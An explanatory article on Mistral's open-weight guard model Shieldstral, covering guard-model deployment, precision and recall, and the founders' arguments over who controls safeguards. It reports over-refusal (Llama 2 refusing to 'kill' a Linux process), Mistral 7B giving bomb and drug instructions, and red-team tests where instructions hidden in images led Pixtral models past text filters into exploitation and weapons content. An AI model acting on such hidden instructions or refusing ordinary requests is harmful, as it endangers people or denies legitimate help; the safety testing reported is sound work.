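# Shieldstral and Mistral's open-weights approach to content moderation

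## What Mistral released in August 2026

Shieldstral is an AI model for content moderation that the French company Mistral released on 4 August 2026. It takes text, an image, or both, together with a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and returns a number between 0 and 1. A higher number means the model leans more strongly towards "yes". Anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and write their own questions, so a children's game and a newspaper's comment section can use it to enforce different rules.

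Mistral's announcement, *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), describes a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model responds), small enough for a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. Mistral's largest public model, Large 4, has a trillion parameters. Mistral's technical documentation page, *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), gives the more exact figure of 3.8 billion and labels the model "Public Preview". Mistral released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute it, including commercially, as long as they pass on the licence text and existing notices.

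The model card that accompanies the download, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, lists twelve languages: English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Russian. Mistral warns there that reliability varies between languages and subject areas because the training data covered them unevenly. Very long documents and disguised text, such as encoded or transliterated text, can also reduce reliability. Mistral trained the model on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and advises users to stay within that length.

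Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023; Mensch had worked at Google's DeepMind and the other two at Meta (Fortune, 2025). Mensch is now chief executive, Lample chief science officer and Lacroix chief technology officer. Mistral's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* lists "returning control to users" among the founders' original aims, and the founders have since argued that whoever deploys a model should also control its safeguards.

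### Open weights, developers and deployers

A model's parameters are also called weights, and a model has open weights when the company that trained it, here Mistral, publishes them for anyone to download. The model still counts as open-weight if the company keeps the training data and code private. A company can also keep the weights private and have customers send their inputs to its servers, which lets it change or withdraw the model at any time.

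Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and people who have downloaded them can study, modify and share them. This benefits a company that uses Shieldstral, because it can keep running version 1.0 unchanged next year, whatever Mistral decides in the meantime. The drawback is that if someone discovers a way to fool version 1.0, Mistral can publish a better version but cannot repair the copies that other people are already running.

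A deployer is the person or organisation that puts a model into a product or service, such as a bank that adds an assistant to its website or a school that gives its pupils a homework tutor. One company can be both developer and deployer, as Mistral is with its own chatbot, but the two roles involve different knowledge. Mistral knows how it trained Shieldstral but cannot know who will use the bank's assistant. The bank has a fair idea of who its users will be and what its regulator and customers will accept.

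That knowledge goes into a policy, a rule stating what content counts as a violation in a given product. Mistral gives the example of content that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. Many moderation models cannot distinguish between the two cases because they were trained on a fixed taxonomy, a list of harm categories that only retraining can change. Shieldstral is policy-adaptive, which means the deployer supplies the policy at the time of use and does not need to retrain the model.

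The technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), by Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, compares the model with ten others and marks four of them as adaptive too, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. Of the four, only the Nvidia model accepts both text and images, and it returns a label, while Shieldstral returns a score. So Shieldstral is new in being small and in combining adaptability, text and image input, and a score.

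### One message through a chat product

Shieldstral is a guard model, a separate model that judges what goes into another model, what comes out of it, or what users post. The main model, which writes the answers, usually has a built-in safeguard: its developer has trained into its weights a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Because a guard model is separate from the main model, a deployer can update, adjust or monitor it independently. The company Astroware AI makes this point in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on its own open-weight guard model.

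Suppose an online pharmacy runs a chat assistant, and a customer types, "How many of these sleeping tablets can I take at once?" The customer could be a careful patient or someone in danger. Before the main model receives the message, the pharmacy's software sends a copy to Shieldstral with a question the pharmacy has written, such as "Does this message suggest that the writer may intend self-harm?" Shieldstral returns a safety score of 0.38. The software flags content that scores above a threshold chosen by the pharmacy. Mistral used 0.5 in its tests, but the pharmacy has chosen 0.3 for this question because it would rather alert its staff too often than miss a person at risk. The software therefore flags the message.

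After Shieldstral judges a request, the deployer decides what to do with it. Astroware lists several options: allow it, block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it. Blocking would be a poor choice here, since someone who may need help would get only an error message. The pharmacy has set its software to hand the conversation to the pharmacist on duty.

With a score of 0.1, the message would have gone on to the main model, which would have answered it or, if its built-in safeguard took effect, refused. The pharmacy can also check the answer before the customer reads it. Its software sends Shieldstral the customer's message and the draft reply with a different question: "Does this response encourage taking more than the recommended dose?" The customer gets the reply if the score is low, or a standard text and a telephone number if it is high. The pharmacy can also ask Shieldstral whether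 the assistant refused to help, and after a month it will know roughly how often the main model refuses ordinary customers.

The meaning of a high score depends on how the question is worded. For the pharmacy's questions, a high score indicates a violation, because "yes" means the content breaks a rule. But one question in Mistral's announcement asks whether an image is safe to show to a minor, so a high score there indicates that the image is acceptable. A deployer who blocks high scores for both kinds of question will block the images that are safe for minors and allow the unsafe ones.

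Not every product needs a check both before and after the main model replies. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard model, describes such models as working in either position, and Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral dévoile un modèle ouvert pour contrôler les contenus générés par l'IA*, an article from the week of the release, describes both for Shieldstral. An early check avoids generating an answer that nobody will see. It matters more if the main model can also take actions, such as issuing a refund, because a check on the final reply may come after the money has been sent. Only a late check can catch a bad answer to an innocent question, but the customer has to wait until the reply is complete and Shieldstral has checked it.

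Deployers and developers have made different choices about where to place the check. Astroware's first release checks only inputs. *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026), a tutorial for Java programmers, shows how to check both the messages sent to a chat service and its replies. A forum can also use Shieldstral without a main model, by asking it the same kind of question about its human members' posts and photographs.

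### Precision, recall and F1

At either gate, the pharmacy can flag a harmless message or let a violation through. According to Astroware, the difficult cases lie near the boundary of a policy, where a journalist, a security engineer or someone supporting a victim uses much the same vocabulary as a person with bad intentions. A filter that reacts to the vocabulary will catch many violations but also annoy many innocent people.

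Researchers measure the two kinds of mistake with two figures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the filter flags. Take a filter that sees 1,000 messages, 100 of them violations. It catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 30 harmless messages. It has then flagged 120 messages in all, so its precision is 90/120, or 0.75, and its recall is 90/100, or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

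F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a useless filter doesn't get a respectable score. A filter that flags all 1,000 messages has perfect recall and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18. The table compares that filter with the one in the example and adds a third line, with invented but plausible counts, for the example filter at a higher threshold.

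| Filter | Violations caught (of 100) | Harmless messages flagged (of 900) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 90 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Same filter, higher threshold | 75 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 900 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The first two lines have almost the same F1 but would result in very different products. Raising the threshold increases missed violations from 10 to 25 and cuts the number of innocent people flagged from 30 to 10. A pharmacy worried about self-harm would want the first line, while a forum whose members resent moderation might prefer the second. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, though few deployers value them equally.

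F1 also depends on how common violations are. In the example, the filter wrongly flags 30 of 900 harmless messages, or about 3.3%. That rate is realistic, since Astroware reports an average of 4.3% for the smaller of its two models over seven sets of test prompts. If the same filter checked 100,000 messages of which only 100 were violations, which is closer to the traffic of an ordinary shop or bank, it would still catch 90 of the violations. But at the same rate of false alarms, it would also flag 3,330 of the 99,900 harmless messages. Precision would fall from 0.75 to below 0.03, and F1 from 0.82 to about 0.05, although the filter itself hasn't changed. The pharmacist on duty would have to read about 37 harmless conversations for each violation the filter caught.

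Calvi and colleagues use F1 as their main measure and report an average of 84.9% for Shieldstral on text, with the threshold at 0.5. A deployer cannot predict from that figure how many false alarms it will get, because the test sets contain a different mix of content from its own traffic. It would have to test the model on a sample of its own messages and then choose a threshold, which is possible because Shieldstral outputs a score rather than only a label.

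The deployer chooses the question, the threshold and how to handle flagged messages, which is the sort of control Mistral's founders want deployers to have. The release could be useful without proving the founders right. A pharmacy can put Shieldstral in front of a closed model rented from another company as easily as in front of an open one, and a deployer who means harm can leave it out. The remaining questions are what Shieldstral offers people who moderate their own deployments and whether it strengthens the founders' case for open weights.

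## What Mistral's founders have argued about who controls a model

Mensch, Lample and Lacroix argued for open weights in a 2023 pitch to investors, before they had a model to release. The pitch later circulated as Mistral AI's *mistral.ai strategic memo* (2024). They wrote that OpenAI and its rivals kept their models secret and let customers use them only through an API, which sends text from a customer's software to the company's servers and returns text. Customers therefore had to hand sensitive data to a system they could not inspect, and sending personal data abroad could expose it to foreign law. The founders proposed to publish the weights of some models under a permissive licence and to give paying customers access to the weights of the rest.

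Mistral's founders have since defended open weights on several grounds. They argue that a deployer that holds the weights can choose its own safeguards, and Shieldstral bears most directly on this claim. They also argue that outsiders can examine the model, that the deployer keeps control of its data and costs, and that no supplier can cut it off.

The founders did not make the claim about safeguards in the memo, and promised something close to the opposite. They said they would release models in stages, after a "red team" of testers had looked for bad behaviour, so that people could use them only for purposes that matched Mistral's values. That promise depends on the developer controlling how its models are used, and a developer can do little to control them once it has given away the weights.

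### Safeguards chosen by the deployer

Mistral changed its position within months. On 27 September 2023 it released its first model, Mistral 7B, and explained its approach in an unsigned post, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023). The team wrote that a company selling access to a closed model controls what its customers' products generate, while application developers who have the weights can set "the guardrails and the editorial tone" themselves. The team treated safeguards and tone as the same kind of choice, and also presented community-backed models as the surest way to fight censorship and bias.

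Mistral 7B soon drew criticism because it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Meta's Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said at a conference in early October, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He argued that the best route to safety is to build a model that can answer anything, then instruct it on what it may and may not answer. He compared models to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware. He said "the application maker", meaning the deployer, is responsible for distributing AI systems safely, but that companies like his own should supply the tools for putting guardrails on models.

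This remark comes closer than any other by the founders to describing Shieldstral in advance. In October 2023 it was only a promise, because Mistral 7B had no moderation mechanism, and Mensch had made deployers responsible for moderation before Mistral gave them any tools for it.

The following month, Mensch applied the same division of labour to legislation. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and some negotiators wanted rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications. Mensch's objection, which Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, was that lawmakers cannot regulate an engine that has no use yet. He argued that they ban malware but don't regulate the programming language C because someone might write malware in it, and he saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that justified treating them differently. Within days Germany, France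 and Italy rejected the push to regulate foundation models, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. Mistral's founding team included Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, but the timing alone doesn't show that Mensch persuaded the three governments.

The comparison with C holds in that the designers of a language cannot foresee every use either, but it is weaker on what the tool contributes to the harm. A compiler only translates a program, so someone who wants to write malware in C has to know how, whereas Mistral 7B gave instructions to someone who asked about bombs. A developer can influence whether a model does this by training in a safeguard or leaving it out, as Mistral had done on purpose.

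Mistral also had a commercial interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. Rules for applications put the cost of compliance on deployers, while rules for foundation models would have put it on Mistral, which was a few months old.

By May 2024 Mensch had gone further, telling TIME, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," and adding that he saw only benefits. (The founders usually say "open source" where the stricter term is open weights.) He was more measured about AI agents, which carry out tasks by running code and using other software. In Computer Weekly's *How Mistral is driving growth through open source and enterprise AI*, he recommended running their code in an isolated environment, treating all outside inputs as unsafe, and adding moderation and evaluation. He said a model's output is partly random, but Mistral can make the whole system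 accurate enough if it can monitor and control what goes in. Here too he placed the safeguards in the system around the model, which is where a guard model is used.

Mistral's argument about who should set a model's safeguards comes from Mensch and from unsigned company posts. Lacroix has often spoken about control, but mostly of infrastructure and data. Lample has said little publicly and appears to have said nothing of note about who should set safeguards.

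Mistral charges nothing for Shieldstral's weights, but it sells organisations help with shaping a model's behaviour through Forge, its platform for training, aligning and evaluating custom models. If developers leave more decisions to deployers, more deployers may want that help.

### Scrutiny by outsiders

The founders made their other safety argument earlier, in the memo. If a company keeps a model secret, they wrote, nobody outside can inspect it to make sure its outputs are safe, so nobody can use it where safety is critical. In the September 2023 post, the team extended the argument from customers to the public, saying that institutions and companies could audit open models for flaws and detect misuse. The team also called open models its "strongest bet" for detecting misinformation.

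Open weights allow much closer study than an API. A researcher can run as many tests as the hardware permits, examine the model's internal calculations, and be sure that the developer has not changed the model between tests. How far this supports Mistral's case depends on what the company publishes, and what it has published falls short of its argument in two ways.

In the memo, the founders objected that closed companies kept their training data secret, which left customers relying on "a machine that has unidentified sources". But almost no company that publishes weights also publishes its training datasets, and Fortune (2025) counted Mistral among those that don't. The founders also called output filtering, the usual remedy, "only a slim and breakable guarantee" that a model would not repeat sensitive material from its training. Three years later Mistral released a filter of its own. The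 founders' remark was about leaked training data rather than content moderation in general, but a guard model that checks replies also acts after the main model has produced the text.

The other gap is that the founders planned from the start to keep "the strongest and most specialised models reserved for negotiated access". The weights of those models were available to customers but not to independent researchers. In March 2025, according to Fortune, Mistral was earning its revenue from premium proprietary models, its AI platform and subscriptions to its assistant, Le Chat. At the time, a Mistral billboard beside a Silicon Valley motorway advertised that most of its models were "actually" open, a dig at Meta, which published weights under more restrictive terms. "It's as open as you can be," Mensch said of Mistral's approach. That was a fair claim about the licence, but it did not cover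 the models that Mistral sold.

The founders also expected that opening their models to scrutiny would win customers in critical industries such as health, where a buyer may have to show an auditor how a system works. They planned to charge these customers for full access to models, including the weights.

### Control over data and cost

A hospital that runs a model on its own servers does not have to send patient records to anyone. In the memo, the founders promised models that would run on private clouds or on a customer's device and make privacy "a non-concern". The September 2023 post added that a company with a choice of open models can cut costs by using a small one for an easy task, and can avoid the risk of leaking its intellectual property through somebody else's API.

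Lacroix has made this case most fully. "The term we use is control," he said in February 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *Mistral AI vs. Silicon Valley*. He said that once Mistral has installed its software, customers can change and add to it, and they own the changes made to the models. He argued that gaining an advantage from AI takes effort, so a company should put that effort into something it owns.

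In the same interview, Lacroix explained how Mistral came to earn money from models it gives away. The company began with open weights, then found that customers needed a platform to run them on, followed by tools and engineers who would work inside their businesses. Later it built its own data centre south of Paris, partly to train its models and partly to rent out. Anyone may use the free models, he said, but getting one into production still takes a lot of expertise, which Mistral sells. Customers who have the staff to run a model themselves do gain control over it, but those who don't will depend on Mistral's engineers instead of an API, though they keep the software.

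Mensch made this argument more pointedly in a July 2026 LinkedIn post, which The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* summarised. He wrote that companies selling closed models are storing more and more data and can see how their customers' businesses work. He alleged that some AI labs "have a track record of going after their most successful customers" by using what they learn this way. In the quoted passage, he names no lab and gives no example. He warned that growth that depends on AI controlled by someone else is not a company's own, and advised companies to keep their data in open systems, set their own rules for what AI may access, and train their own models, even if the effort looked daunting.

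The warning is about competition and, apart from the advice on access rules, has little to do with preventing harm. The summary contains nothing about choosing safeguards. The Decoder called the arguments valid but added that Mensch was "arguing his own book". It noted that Mistral could not match the top closed models on performance, and so had most to gain from customers who cared about something else. It also said that large general models have repeatedly beaten specialised ones on the specialised models' own tests, provided the general models' training data included the relevant knowledge.

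One experiment that The Decoder cited partly supports Mensch's argument. The hedge fund Bridgewater and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab further trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, on the judgements of Bridgewater's own investors. The retrained model reached 84.7% accuracy on financial documents, against 78.2% for the best frontier model, and cost almost 14 times less to run. Both companies have products to sell and measured the results themselves, but the experiment still shows what private expertise can add when a company can retrain a model. Because Qwen is a Chinese model, the result supports using open weights in general but gives no particular reason to buy from Mistral.

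### Independence from a supplier

In 2023 the founders described the lack of a serious European competitor as a major geopolitical issue. That October, Mensch told the conference that many European organisations would not want to rely on American providers, and that "there is a geographical stake here that we are willing to exploit."

The risk became more concrete in June 2026, when the Trump administration restricted the distribution of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In an interview with Joel Khalili of WIRED that summer, Mensch compared AI to electricity, saying a country needs several sources "so that nobody can turn you off". He had told a conference in Paris that the alternative to open source winning was "a pretty dark world". Without open source, he said, a few companies would become so powerful that they were "state-like", and would act aggressively to stop anyone competing with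 them.

In a 2026 podcast interview, Lample said he was also frightened by a future in which a few companies keep the best models closed and decide who may use them. He added that openness helps scientific research, a reason the other two stress less. He and Lacroix had worked on Llama at Meta, and he recalled that university researchers could do little work on large language models until they had weights to experiment with. People with that access developed several training methods now in wide use.

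Lacroix made a more modest case at a Fortune conference in June 2026. *‘Getting control where we can’* (Gerut, 2026) reports that he wanted customers to have a choice "on all layers of the stack", including whether to run a task on their own premises or on servers in their own country. He conceded that the advanced chips in that stack come mostly from American companies and that Europe has no equivalent. He thought it was too early for Mistral to design a chip. He also said the aim was "not really about not being American", although coming from Europe made Mistral look more neutral.

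Nobody can switch off weights that a bank has already downloaded and runs in its own building, so Mensch is right about that model. But the bank still needs chips and will eventually want a newer model. Mistral also depends on others. In February 2024 it agreed to offer its models to Microsoft's customers in exchange for computing resources, and The Decoder estimates that US investors hold about 30% of its shares.

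Mistral also earns a good deal from customers who do not run the weights themselves. In a 2026 post about regional hosting, Mistral AI offered them a choice of the region where it processes their data and a guaranteed level of service. Such a customer has moved from an American supplier to a French one, and is better placed than before if the hosted model is also open, because it could take the weights elsewhere. Nicolas Granatino, an investor in Mistral, told WIRED that a company can make money by running the infrastructure and by helping clients customise models with their own data. WIRED also reported that Mistral's revenue had grown twentyfold in a year. Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies, attributed this favourable position to the EU's wish for technological sovereignty and to American hostility rather than to the quality of the models, which he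 called "not spectacular".

In 2023 Mensch argued that a model should answer any question and explained who should then restrain it. By 2026 he and Lacroix were talking mainly about customers' data, customers' dependence on suppliers, and the power of a few American companies. Shieldstral bears on the earlier argument, which Mensch, its best-known advocate, has made less often lately.

### The July 2026 letter and the Open Secure AI Alliance

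Mistral released Shieldstral during an American dispute about open weights. Chinese open-weight models had become popular in the United States, and the Trump administration was considering whether to restrict them. White House adviser David Sacks publicly supported open weights, while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

On Friday 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter supporting open-weight AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has objected that nobody can revoke or update weights after their release. Axios suggested that a company's source of income helps to predict its position. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits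 from every additional model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to models that only they hold. By that reasoning, Mistral's position should be closer to Nvidia's, since Mistral earns much of its money from services around models.

The signatories asked policymakers to encourage open frontier models and to respond to the risks by strengthening the open ecosystem instead of prohibiting it. The Linux Foundation, itself a signatory, summarised their case in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). It wrote that open weights widen access, increase competition and leave users in control of their data and of what they build. Mistral's founders had been making much of the same argument since 2023. The foundation also acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace, whereas Mensch had told TIME two years earlier that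 he saw no risk.

The following Monday Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that develop and share open tools for securing software and AI agents. Nvidia set out the group's position in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. It wrote that the world needs both open and closed models, that people can misuse either kind, and that those who defend computer systems need tools they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. As an example, it cited a recent intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, where closed models had refused to help analyse the attack. Nvidia asked governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

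The membership has grown since then. The Linux Foundation's launch-day list has 37 names and does not include Mistral, but a list that StorageReview printed soon afterwards does. On 4 August, the day Mistral released Shieldstral, Amazon joined and Nvidia put the total at more than 120. Nvidia's list in late October 2026 had about that many names, including Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were still absent.

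A company's absence from the alliance doesn't reliably show its view of open weights, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed the letter. Mistral's description of itself as an "inaugural member" doesn't mean that it was a member on the first day, since Nvidia calls every company on the October list an inaugural partner.

Security specialists gave the alliance a mixed reception. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster (*NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, 2026) that the major frontier developers needed to take part and that the industry needed liability rules for agents that exceed their instructions. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, saw many such initiatives as attempts to set standards before governments legislate.

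The alliance has since become a Linux Foundation project, and its stated purpose remains cyber defence. The Open Secure AI Alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* lists guardrails among the parts of an AI system that should be open to inspection and testing, which gives Shieldstral a small place in the alliance's programme. The members' arguments concern finding flaws, containing attacks and controlling what agents do. The alliance takes no position on whether a forum or a pharmacy should write its own rules about content. Nvidia's round-up of members' contributions, *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, mentions Shieldstral in one sentence. Mistral and Nvidia also had closer ties than shared membership. In March 2026, according to Nvidia, Mensch had said that Mistral would take a leading role in training models with Nvidia.

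### What Mistral claimed for Shieldstral

In the announcement, Mistral argued for adaptable policies. It said that the right answer to a safety question depends on "the product, the audience, and the moment", and that no single set of categories is correct because definitions of harm differ between applications.

Mistral wrote much less about openness. It named the licence, mentioned the alliance in one sentence, and ended a list of five highlights with "Open — Apache 2.0 weights". It did not argue that deployers rather than developers should be responsible for safeguards, and it said nothing about regulation, dependence on American companies or the dangers of closed models. It did promote Forge, which it had used to build Shieldstral.

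A model can also be adaptable without being open. If Mistral had kept the weights private and sold Shieldstral through an API, deployers could still have applied their own policies by writing their own questions and choosing their own thresholds. With the published weights, they can also keep users' messages in-house, keep a version for as long as it is useful, and retrain the model.

The technical report, *Shieldstral*, makes the same case for adaptability in more detail, without appealing to openness. Its credits list Lample as a core contributor and Lacroix as a contributor. This is evidence that the two founders worked on the model, but it doesn't show that either meant it as an answer to the question of who should control safeguards. Mensch, who took a public position on that question, is not listed.

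In 2023 Mensch said that companies like Mistral should give application developers the tools to make models safe. Shieldstral is such a tool, so it is reasonable to infer a link between it and the founders' argument. Few people would dispute that companies should supply these tools. The disputed question is whether a company that does so may leave built-in safeguards out of its models.

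## Where a safeguard can sit and who can change it there

A company that leaves built-in safeguards out of a model relies on safeguards elsewhere. The deployer can write one into the system prompt, the instructions its software places before every conversation. It can also send messages to a moderation service that another company hosts, or run a guard model itself. The table compares these three places with the main model's own weights.

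| Place | Who writes the rules | Who sees the messages | Who can change or remove the safeguard | What happens when the supplier changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's weights | The developer | Whoever runs the model | The developer, and anyone who has the weights | A hosted model changes; a downloaded copy doesn't |
| System prompt | The deployer, sometimes using the developer's wording | Whoever runs the model | The deployer | The wording stays, but a new model may follow it differently |
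| Hosted moderation service | The host defines categories; the deployer adjusts thresholds | The host | The host can change it; the deployer can stop using it | Scores and categories may change |
| Guard model run by the deployer | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer | Nothing, until the deployer installs the new version |

### In the main model's weights

Criticism of Mistral 7B after its release in September 2023 covered more than bomb-making. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reported that the model readily gave harmful answers about violence, discrimination and drugs. The outlet relied on its own tests and on 178 questions and answers compiled by Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher.

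Röttger's main complaint was about disclosure. Mistral had not mentioned any safety evaluation, and Röttger said that if it meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have made that clear from the start. According to 404 Media, Mistral added a notice to its release page, *Mistral 7B* (2023), only after Röttger had posted examples of the model's answers. In the notice, the company wrote that the chat version had no moderation mechanism and invited the community to help make it respect guardrails. The delay weakens Mensch's argument that safety is the deployer's job, because deployers can make up for a missing safeguard only if they know it is missing.

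The model did refuse some requests. 404 Media found that it refused one question about attacking a woman but answered another that was very similar. Mistral had trained the chat version on publicly available instruction datasets, and the model may have learned some refusals from them. If so, it had a kind of built-in safeguard, but nobody had decided what it should cover.

Anyone who has the weights of Mistral 7B can train more refusals into the model or remove the few it has. A customer who uses a model through Mistral's API has less control and can be affected by the company's updates. Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, the company may change experimental and preview models without notice. It does not change finished versions and gives six months' notice before retiring them, but software set to use the "latest" version moves to the next one automatically, and the customer's product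 will refuse different things if the new version does.

### In the system prompt

Later in October 2023, the paper on the model, *Mistral 7B*, described two of the guardrail tools that Mensch had promised. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, including all three founders, wrote the paper.

One safeguard was a system prompt of four short sentences, which instructed the model to be helpful and to avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content. With this prompt, the model refused all 175 unsafe requests in Mistral's test, but its score on MT-Bench, which rates chat answers out of ten, fell from 6.84 to 6.58. The system prompt Meta wrote for Llama 2 lowered the score more, to 6.38.

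Jiang and colleagues also gave an example of excessive caution. They asked both models how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a running program. Llama 2 refused when given Meta's system prompt, while Mistral 7B answered correctly with Mistral's. Both answered correctly without a system prompt.

A deployer can rewrite or delete such a prompt in seconds, and so can anyone who runs the weights at home. The prompt is therefore easy to adapt to a product, but it doesn't protect against someone who runs the model in order to misuse it. People who use the deployer's product cannot delete the prompt, though they can try to persuade the model to ignore it. The prompt's effect also depends on the model, so if a supplier replaces a hosted model, the same four sentences may lead to more or fewer refusals.

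The other tool was a prompt that made Mistral 7B act as a moderator. The model had to label a message, or its own answer, as acceptable or as belonging to one of three groups: illegal activities; hateful, harassing or violent content; and unqualified advice, for instance on law, medicine or finance. The deployer could then choose which groups to filter.

Jiang and colleagues reported a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.6% for this method, but they counted acceptable prompts as the positives. To compare these figures with those for a guard model, one has to recalculate them with violations as the positives. They describe their test set as balanced. If it had 1,000 acceptable prompts and 1,000 unacceptable ones, the model would have wrongly flagged 44 acceptable prompts and let through about 6 unacceptable ones. That gives a recall of 99.4% and a precision of about 95.8%.

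In 2023, a deployer could already run its own filter and choose, within three groups, what to filter. It could also have rewritten the prompt with its own rules, though Mistral had published results only for the three groups. But each check required an extra run of a general-purpose model. Shieldstral has about half as many parameters, and Mistral trained it specifically to apply rules that deployers write.

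### In a hosted moderation service

Mistral kept its next moderation tool on its own servers. It announced the service, which it already used for its chatbot, Le Chat, in *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) on 7 November 2024. A deployer sends text and gets back a score for each of nine categories, such as violence, self-harm and medical advice. The underlying model was a retrained version of Ministral 8B, according to Silicon Republic's *Mistral AI launches new API for content moderation* (2024). Mistral published results on its own test set, but Dataconomy noted that it had not compared the service with established rivals such as OpenAI's.

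Mistral released the current version, Mistral Moderation 2603, on 12 March 2026, and Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) listed no newer one in mid-November. It has eleven categories:

- sexual content
- hate and discrimination
- violence and threats
- dangerous behaviour
- crime
- self-harm
- health advice
- financial advice
- legal advice
- personal information
- jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get round a model's safeguards

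The jailbreaking category is new, and dangerous behaviour and crime, which were a single category in the 2024 version, are now separate. The service is free and accepts up to 128,000 tokens, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026). That limit is four times the length Mistral recommends for Shieldstral.

Mistral defines the categories. A deployer can set its own threshold for each category or turn the category off, according to Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing*. These controls would be too crude for the online pharmacy in the earlier example. The health category covers any attempt to get detailed medical advice, which many of the pharmacy's customers want. The pharmacy could raise the threshold or turn the category off, but it couldn't narrow the category to cover only advice to exceed the recommended dose.

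Mistral recommends that deployers include their thresholds in each request to the main model. Mistral then checks the customer's message first and, if a score exceeds its threshold, blocks the message and returns an error. This method doesn't check replies. To check those, or to pass a worrying message to the pharmacist on duty, the pharmacy would have to call the moderation service separately and write software to act on the scores. It would also have to decide what to do when the moderation service fails. Mistral's recommended method has a setting that blocks messages when this happens, and deployers that leave it off risk letting messages through unchecked.

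Mistral plans to keep improving its moderation model and warns that customers may have to recalibrate rules based on its scores. Suppose the pharmacy flags self-harm at 0.3, and a new version gives 0.25 to a message that the old one scored at 0.38. The message now goes through, although the pharmacy has changed nothing. A deployer can postpone the problem by requesting an exact version, but only until Mistral retires it. Mistral has already deprecated the 2024 version and, in *Mistral Moderation 2411*, told customers to move to the new one. Customers who move need two thresholds for dangerous and criminal content instead of one.

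Mistral also receives every message that it checks. In May 2024 it began keeping API customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days to monitor abuse, according to Open Terms Archive's *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024). Customers can ask Mistral to keep nothing, but they must explain why, and Mistral AI's *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* says the company may refuse. Unless Mistral grants the request, it reviews API use for its own enforcement purposes and not only on the customer's instructions, according to *Automated Moderation and Abuse Monitoring as Controller*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

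Customers on Mistral's platform must also follow Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), which prohibits professional advice, including health advice, "without proper qualification". Mistral can suspend or close the accounts of customers who break it. If the pharmacy turns off the health category, it removes its own check, but Mistral's rule still applies. The policy does not cover Mistral's open models, or products that customers run on their own infrastructure. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) found that an update in September 2026 did not substantively change this scope.

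OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon host comparable services. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), a paper on the trade-offs between kinds of guardrail, calls such services "black-box safety layers", meaning that customers can see the result of a check but not how the model reached it.

### Enkrypt AI's tests of the Pixtral models

Mistral launched its moderation service for text only, although it had already begun to release models that also accept images. In May 2025 the American company Enkrypt AI published tests of two such models, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B. *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* (Davies, 2025) reports that the testers used 500 specially designed prompts and reached the larger model through Amazon's cloud and the smaller one through Mistral. The harmful answers came from instructions hidden in image files, which could get past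 a text-only filter.

Enkrypt found the two models 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text related to child sexual exploitation, and 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

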